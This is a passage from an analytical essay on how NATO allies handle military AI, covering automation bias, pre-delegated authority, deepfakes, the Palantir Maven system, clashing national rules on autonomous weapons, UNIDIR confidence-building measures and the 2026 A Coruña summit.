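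Training can also lead people to trust a system too much, as it did with the Patriot crews. Horowitz and Kahn mention the Patriot accidents of 2003 in a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That explains only part of what happened in Kuwait, because the crew did have an IFF check and it seemed to confirm the threat. Kahn and colleagues point out that when people trust a system more than it deserves because they are following their organisation's procedures, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. A West Point graduate with well-calibrated trust would have seen the same symbol on the screen and had the same minute to decide.

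Teaching crews to distrust their computers would not prevent mistaken shootdowns. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

### Less time, and authority given in advance

A minute is too short to consult another capital, and Lin-Greenberg expects AI to push more decisions towards that timescale because it will speed up both the allies' operations and the enemy's. He describes an American exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent another sensor to look, and AI then chose the best available weapon and passed the target to a nearby destroyer. In a real crisis, allies who learned that an enemy was about to move mobile missile launchers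 out of their garrison would have to agree on a response before the launchers dispersed.

Faster detection can also give governments more time to decide. If AI notices preparations for an invasion two days sooner than analysts would have, governments gain two days. Lin-Greenberg's argument is strongest when time is short because the target is about to disappear or the enemy itself is moving faster.

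NATO has had to adapt to shrinking decision time before. Until 1978, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe, which would give NATO's leaders a week to decide how to respond. As the Soviet bloc modernised its forces, the estimate fell to 14 days and the time to decide fell to four days. NATO responded by improving its communications, holding more exercises and giving its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures when there was no time to ask. This last step is known as pre-delegation, in which political leaders authorise commanders beforehand to act in specified circumstances.

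The precedent shows that an alliance can adapt to a shorter deadline, but four days still gives ministers time to meet. Missile defence requires decisions at closer to the speeds Lin-Greenberg has in mind. An interceptor has to launch within minutes, so NATO considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming missiles under set rules, which a group of experts recommended in 2010.

Governments give up some control when they pre-delegate authority. They have to settle in advance what they would otherwise debate with the facts in front of them, and a junior commander may then use force in a way they did not want. The Patriot battery shows how this can happen even under a narrow rule. The crew had authority to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, but the computer's criteria largely determined what counted as one. Those criteria were too broad, which in practice made the crew's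 authority too broad as well.

An AI classifier would raise the same problem, and allies would have to agree on how accurate it must be and what a commander may do. They would also have to decide whether an unmanned aircraft calls for the same response as a manned one. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump argued that the two called for different responses.

Kunertova nevertheless recommends pre-delegation for situations with very little time, along with a shared understanding of what would count as escalation. At a workshop for that study, experts ranked possible responses to an imagined attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, to physical strikes. If governments shared this preference, they could let commanders jam drones at once and keep decisions on strikes for themselves. But the workshop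 was a single event in Washington, and a government whose own cities were under attack might rank the options differently.

### Forged orders and statements

Letting commanders act without asking permission also makes them more useful targets for deception. Lin-Greenberg expects enemies to use deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images that imitate real people or places. One common method trains one neural network to produce fakes and another to detect them, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell its fakes from genuine images. An enemy could send troops a false order in their general's voice, or produce a fake satellite image of an attack being prepared. The US Army's manual on deception treats false orders in an enemy commander's name as a legitimate ruse.

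Multinational forces may be easier to fool, because officers know less about their partners' procedures and may never have heard the general speak. Pre-delegation increases this danger by removing a call to headquarters that could have exposed a fake. But it can also help, because a commander who already has authority to act does not need to wait for an order that an enemy might forge.

Lin-Greenberg's real example is a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned an executive's voice and got someone at a British energy company to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. A military case came in March 2022, when hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered it with a real video. The fake targeted one country's army, and an alliance might need longer to reply if several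 governments had to agree on what to say.

Deepfakes could also exploit governments' fears of abandonment and entrapment. A fake clip of an American president refusing to defend a small ally would be more believable because Trump had publicly questioned the value of defending some NATO members. Lin-Greenberg suggests detection software and an allied agency to warn troops and the public about fakes. Fake orders are simpler to guard against, because a unit can require a code or a call back on a known line before it acts, but these checks are of little use against a video aimed at voters.

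### NATO's Maven Smart System

In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, a common AI system for its own headquarters, as NCIA announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is made by the American software company Palantir and named after Project Maven, the programme that Google left in 2018. It combines data from many sources and uses AI, including large language models, to help staff follow a battle and plan operations in one place. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, citing *The Times*, reported in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026) that NATO was using it to track Russian troops and analyse intelligence.

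The evidence on speed comes from American forces. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. No comparable measurement for NATO seems to be public. After NATO had installed the system at its military headquarters in Belgium and at its command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, Janes reported Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

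American results may not carry over to NATO, because the United States can approve its own targets. Maven can find targets faster, but that does not make governments agree on them faster. If allies insisted on reviewing individual targets, as they did over Kosovo, a quicker system would mostly increase the number awaiting approval. It could still help if it gave all the governments the same information earlier, so that they spent less time arguing about the facts. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* warns against assuming this benefit, since AI can add to confusion as well as reduce it.

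NATO's Maven system reached full operating capability in June 2026, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report that puts the price at €480 million. By late 2026, France and Germany had opted out, and France had built its own system, Arcadia. But Poland had signed a contract for Maven, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

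So Maven removes only some mismatches. Officers at two NATO headquarters can work from the same display, but they still depend on what each country agrees to put into it, and NATO has to connect Maven to the systems of members that use something else. A common system can also spread errors. If Maven mislabels a fuel tanker as a missile launcher, every headquarters may see a launcher. NATO could reduce that risk by running several separately trained models inside the system and showing commanders where they disagree. CSIS likewise warns that a one-size-fits-all approach to data and models is likely to fail.

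The shared supplier worries some Europeans more. In October 2026 Ukraine reported a restriction on its use of Starshield, a military satellite service from the American company SpaceX. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered Ukraine's interceptor drones. Palantir then assured Europeans that NATO's system had no "kill switch", as Gray (2026) reported in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system as Europeans fear*. Palantir executive Louis Mosley said that neither the company nor the US government could turn Maven off.

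Even if that is right, it answers only part of the worry. Starshield kept running in Ukraine but stopped doing one thing that Ukraine needed. A supplier could likewise leave Maven running but withhold updates or repairs, and an AI system that nobody updates will gradually get worse at recognising new equipment. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on a code of conduct for dealing with AI companies and keep secondary systems that its staff have practised using. Those would be useful in a dispute with Palantir or if an enemy cut the links to Maven.

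## Different rules: UNIDIR's confidence-building measures and the policy gap between allies

Two allied officers looking at the same Maven display may have different orders. One may be free to attack a target that the software has found, while the other must ask a lawyer first or is barred from using AI to choose targets. A common system cannot remove this difference, because the orders come from each officer's own government.

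### One network, several sets of rules

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, describes how different rules could affect allies who connect autonomous weapons to one network. One ally requires a person to authorise each attack, another allows a weapon to attack on its own within an area commanders have approved, and a third treats the same attack as routine self-defence that needs no specific permission. If the cautious ally's radar finds a target and a partner's drone destroys it seconds later, the cautious ally may find it has helped with a strike its own rules would have forbidden.

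Over Kosovo, a government could enforce a national caveat because its pilot could turn back. With an automatic link between a radar and a drone, nobody is in that position. It is also unclear whether the country that owned the drone, the country whose radar found the target, or the commander who configured the network would be accountable for a strike. Oktenli notes that the allies have not decided this in advance.

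The multinational commander may not have time to settle such conflicts during an attack because, as Oktenli notes, autonomous weapons are meant to act faster than a commander can decide. But a commander still decides whether to connect the weapons, where, and for how long. If the allies know each other's rules, they can discuss these conflicts while planning the operation.

Oktenli compares Germany with the United States to show that allies differ. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately flexible standard. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the German text was the programme of a government that left office in 2025, and a weapon that an officer sends into an approved area might satisfy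 both documents. The allies disagree mainly about how much control is enough, and they lack common terms for discussing it. NATO expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. NATO's six principles for responsible military AI require systems to be lawful, accountable and governable, but they don't determine whose rule applies when two members' systems act together.

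Legal reviews can also divide allies. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members that are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Each country does its own reviews, so two allies may reach different conclusions about the same weapon if they read the law differently or have seen different test results. With AI, reviewers must also decide how much retraining makes an approved weapon count as new.

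Oktenli proposes that each country declare its rule in a form that computers can read. The network would apply the strictest rule any participant had declared and record which rule it used. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in joint exercises.

The record would help investigators after an accident, but applying the strictest rule has drawbacks. Waiting for a person's approval may mean losing the target in a planned strike, or losing lives when a missile is on its way, and a country under attack is unlikely to wait because of a partner's rule. The default would also give each participant something like the veto that slowed the Kosovo campaign, and the less cautious allies might respond by leaving the strict ones off the network. Allies could reduce these problems by keeping the default for planned strikes and negotiating a separate rule for missile defence. They would also have to keep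 the declarations secret, since an enemy would want to know which attacks need a person's approval.

### American and European policy in 2026

In its November 2026 brief, ICDS argues that the United States and Europe are moving apart. European governments had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would follow a shared set of principles. According to ICDS, competition with China has led the second Trump administration to drop many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. ICDS says Washington now puts speed first, while Europeans care more about introducing AI safely and accountably. The two American documents it cites support the claim about speed better than the claim about abandoned concerns.

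In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The armed forces are to receive the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and contracts with AI companies must permit "any lawful use".

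These policies could affect an ally through the weapons it buys. If the Pentagon had waived a test, the buyer's lawyers would not have the result for their own review. If the supplier replaced the model every few months, the lawyers might have to repeat the review each time. The ally could refuse the updates, but its version would then gradually diverge from the American one, and the two forces would again be using different models to assess the same target.

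The other document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps more of the old concerns than ICDS suggests. It calls for faster adoption, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, orders standard testing methods, and says that commanders remain accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties when their forces use AI. Four of NATO's six principles (lawfulness, accountability, reliability and governability) have close counterparts in it. The clearest omission is NATO's principle that people should be able to understand and trace how a system reached its output. NATO also asks its members to reduce bias, whereas the memorandum addresses only "ideological bias".

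The two sides still share much of their vocabulary, and the practical question is how much delay each will accept for testing. A memorandum that requires testing and a strategy that lets officials waive it can lead to quite different results, depending on how often officials use the waiver.

Both documents barely mention allies. The strategy says the United States will draw on its partners' "access, capabilities, investments, and insights". The White House memorandum mentions allies once, in an instruction to share findings about threats from foreign AI, and the interoperability it calls for is between American agencies. The memorandum also orders those agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, the same assurance that Europeans wanted about Maven.

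The memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. An ally that had written its own rules to fit the current wording might therefore have to check them annually.

The German Marshall Fund (2026), a transatlantic think tank, agrees with ICDS that views on AI in targeting have diverged. It adds that the United States and its allies have never adopted a basic common standard for military AI, which implies that their earlier consensus was loose.

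### UNIDIR's studies

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied how governments might reduce the risks of military AI without waiting for a treaty. Its early work on data helps explain why one country may not accept another's approval of a weapon.

UNIDIR (2021) explained that an autonomous system needs complete, accurate and relevant data that resemble the data used to build and test it. War makes this difficult, because conditions change and the enemy tries to mislead the sensors. In UNIDIR's study *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) concluded that such systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

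The study covers autonomous systems in conflict in general, but its argument matters to any country that relies on a partner's weapon. If an American drone passed its tests in a desert and then joined a NATO force in the Baltic winter, the Baltic governments would have reason to demand their own tests, however much they trusted the United States.

UNIDIR then turned to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of escalation. It published a framing paper in 2022 and a taxonomy of risks in 2023, for which it interviewed Lin-Greenberg. The taxonomy divides risks into two groups. The first comes from the technology itself and includes accidents, cyberattacks and poor cooperation between people and machines. The second affects international security and consists of miscalculation, escalation and the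 spread of weapons. All of these could cause problems for an alliance, but the taxonomy has no separate category for relations between allies.

The project's last report, Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), does not discuss allied or combined operations either. The project concerned relations among all states and included civilian uses of AI that affect international security.

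Most of the precedents in the report are measures agreed between rivals. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to voluntary measures such as telling each other about major military exercises and inviting observers. Later agreements added inspections and limits on large exercises. These steps made it easier to distinguish an exercise from preparations for an attack.

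Voluntary reporting can also fail to build trust. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report on their laboratories and research every year, but Puscas writes that the reports have been few and inconsistent. Some governments don't have the staff to report, but more often they lack the will. A report that contradicts public information can increase suspicion, although the cause may be a mistake between two ministries. Exchanging AI test results could have the same effect if one ally published a good score and its partners then saw the system fail.

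### The May 2024 survey

In May 2024 UNIDIR held a closed workshop with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored possible confidence-building measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, meaning whether governments would agree to them, and on likely impact. The table gives the average scores for the measures most relevant to the problems allies face, with two others for comparison.

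| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks on doctrine and rules of engagement, to discuss scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Pay for or sponsor training for legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles or limits for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
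| Publish how legal reviews are done | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a new UN expert group | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas suggests that the military talks scored well for both impact and acceptability because they deal with serious risks and commit governments only to talking. Agreed limits scored slightly higher for impact and lower for acceptability, perhaps because they would involve a political promise. The delegates also preferred helping other countries with legal reviews to publishing details of their own. The new expert group may have done less well because people are generally tired of new forums. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions", and small delegations have trouble staffing the existing forums.

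These explanations are reasonable guesses, since the scores do not show why delegates gave them. Puscas warns that the results are only illustrative of this consultation and that a larger group might have answered differently. The report does not give the number of states that took part. If 20 delegates voted and two of them had scored a proposal one point lower, its average would have fallen by 0.1, so the gap between 3.4 and 3.3 means very little. The new UN group's low score is a clearer result. Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. Puscas says this happened with a related proposal for a new international mechanism on AI safety, which some delegates scored highly despite its low average.

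The survey is even weaker evidence of what allies want, because a delegate considering whether to publish legal methods had to think about every possible reader, including rivals. That delegate's government might share far more with a partner under an agreement on classified information.

### Whether the measures would help allies

Workshop participants pointed out that confidence-building measures were historically agreements between adversaries, which is a good reason to doubt that an alliance needs them. Rivals used them because they had few other ways to learn what the other side was doing. NATO members already have a permanent council, joint headquarters and shared exercises, and can tell each other things that no government would put in a UN report. If they still withhold their test records, another forum alone will not change their minds.

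Allies and rivals also fear different things. The Helsinki measures helped states that worried about a surprise attack from the other side. Knowing that a military exercise is not preparation for an attack does little to ease an ally's fear of entrapment or abandonment.

Yet existing channels have not closed the relevant policy gaps. In Oktenli's scenario, the cautious ally is surprised because nobody had worked through the conflict between the allies' rules. Talks on doctrine and rules of engagement are meant to do that. They would not make the rules the same, but a commander who knew the differences could plan around them. For example, the cautious ally could provide radar data for missile defence but withhold it from autonomous strikes, or its partner could agree to have an officer approve any strike that relied on that data. Allies have handled national caveats in roughly this way for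 decades, but it works only if they declare them before the operation.

A simpler measure from cybersecurity might help allies understand each other's terms. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes NATO countries and Russia, agreed to list and explain their national terms for computer security to each other because they had no common definitions. NATO members could do the same for words such as "authorise", "supervise" and "human control". This would take very little effort and could reveal important differences, such as one ally counting approval of a whole area as authorisation for every attack within it when another does not.

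Sharing good practice in testing would help less than the survey score might suggest. A description of how a country tests its models does not show Lynch's commander how often a particular model misses a launcher. Joint testing would, because both countries would see how the same system performed against the same targets. It would also reduce the problem Holland Michel describes, since the allies could test the system where they expected to fight, but some failures will still appear only in war. The workshop's discussion of a way to report unexpected behaviour by AI systems is more relevant to those failures. A standing arrangement could require allies to report serious errors, such as the one behind the Patriot shootdown, and to say what they had changed.

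Allies could jointly test their rules as well as their machines. The AUKUS trials showed that three countries could update and share a model, but the published accounts do not describe a disagreement over whether to use it. In an exercise, officers from each country could receive the same detections and decide, under their own rules, whether to attack. The organisers would then know how often the countries differed, and whether they did so in planned strikes or in self-defence. Puscas recommends tabletop exercises with concrete scenarios for states in general, and allies could run them with their real rules and equipment. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement, so Oktenli's gap could be anything from a rare nuisance to a regular obstacle.

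### The A Coruña summit

UNIDIR's list has not become a formal set of measures. The nearest thing to a wider agreement has come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments attend alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a "Call to Action" and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action", neither of which is legally binding. UNIDIR advised the host governments, and at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, it led discussions on putting the principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026).

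The summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, had the same aim. In it, REAIM (2026) called for steps towards carrying out the principles of the earlier documents and asked countries to help each other write policies and guidelines. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also encourage states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That resembles UNIDIR's measures on testing and legal review, but each government decides what the exception covers and could use it to keep withholding test results from allies.

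Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the document at the time. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that the number had risen to 40 by late February, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul document. Neither the United States nor China was among the 40, although the United States had endorsed the Seoul text. A later list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration*, has 45 countries, including the American allies Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Turkey, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

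Of NATO's 32 members, 24 are on that list. The United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia are missing, so the split is not simply between the United States and its European allies. Poland and the Baltic states all border Russia, and they might fear that a promise of restraint would bind them but not Russia. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed the document. A country may also be missing only because a ministry had not finished its paperwork.

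Endorsement is also a poor guide to what a country's forces may do. Two endorsers could still disagree about whether a weapon may attack within an approved area, because general principles leave that to national rules. The United States did not endorse, but NSPM-11, issued four months later, calls for several of the same things, including testing and human accountability. The refusal is therefore better evidence that the United States does not want to make such commitments alongside other states than that it rejects all of their content. Allies still lose out, because the United States can change a commitment it makes only to itself without consulting them.

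According to RSIS, it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit, and any future summit would have to do more than produce another document.
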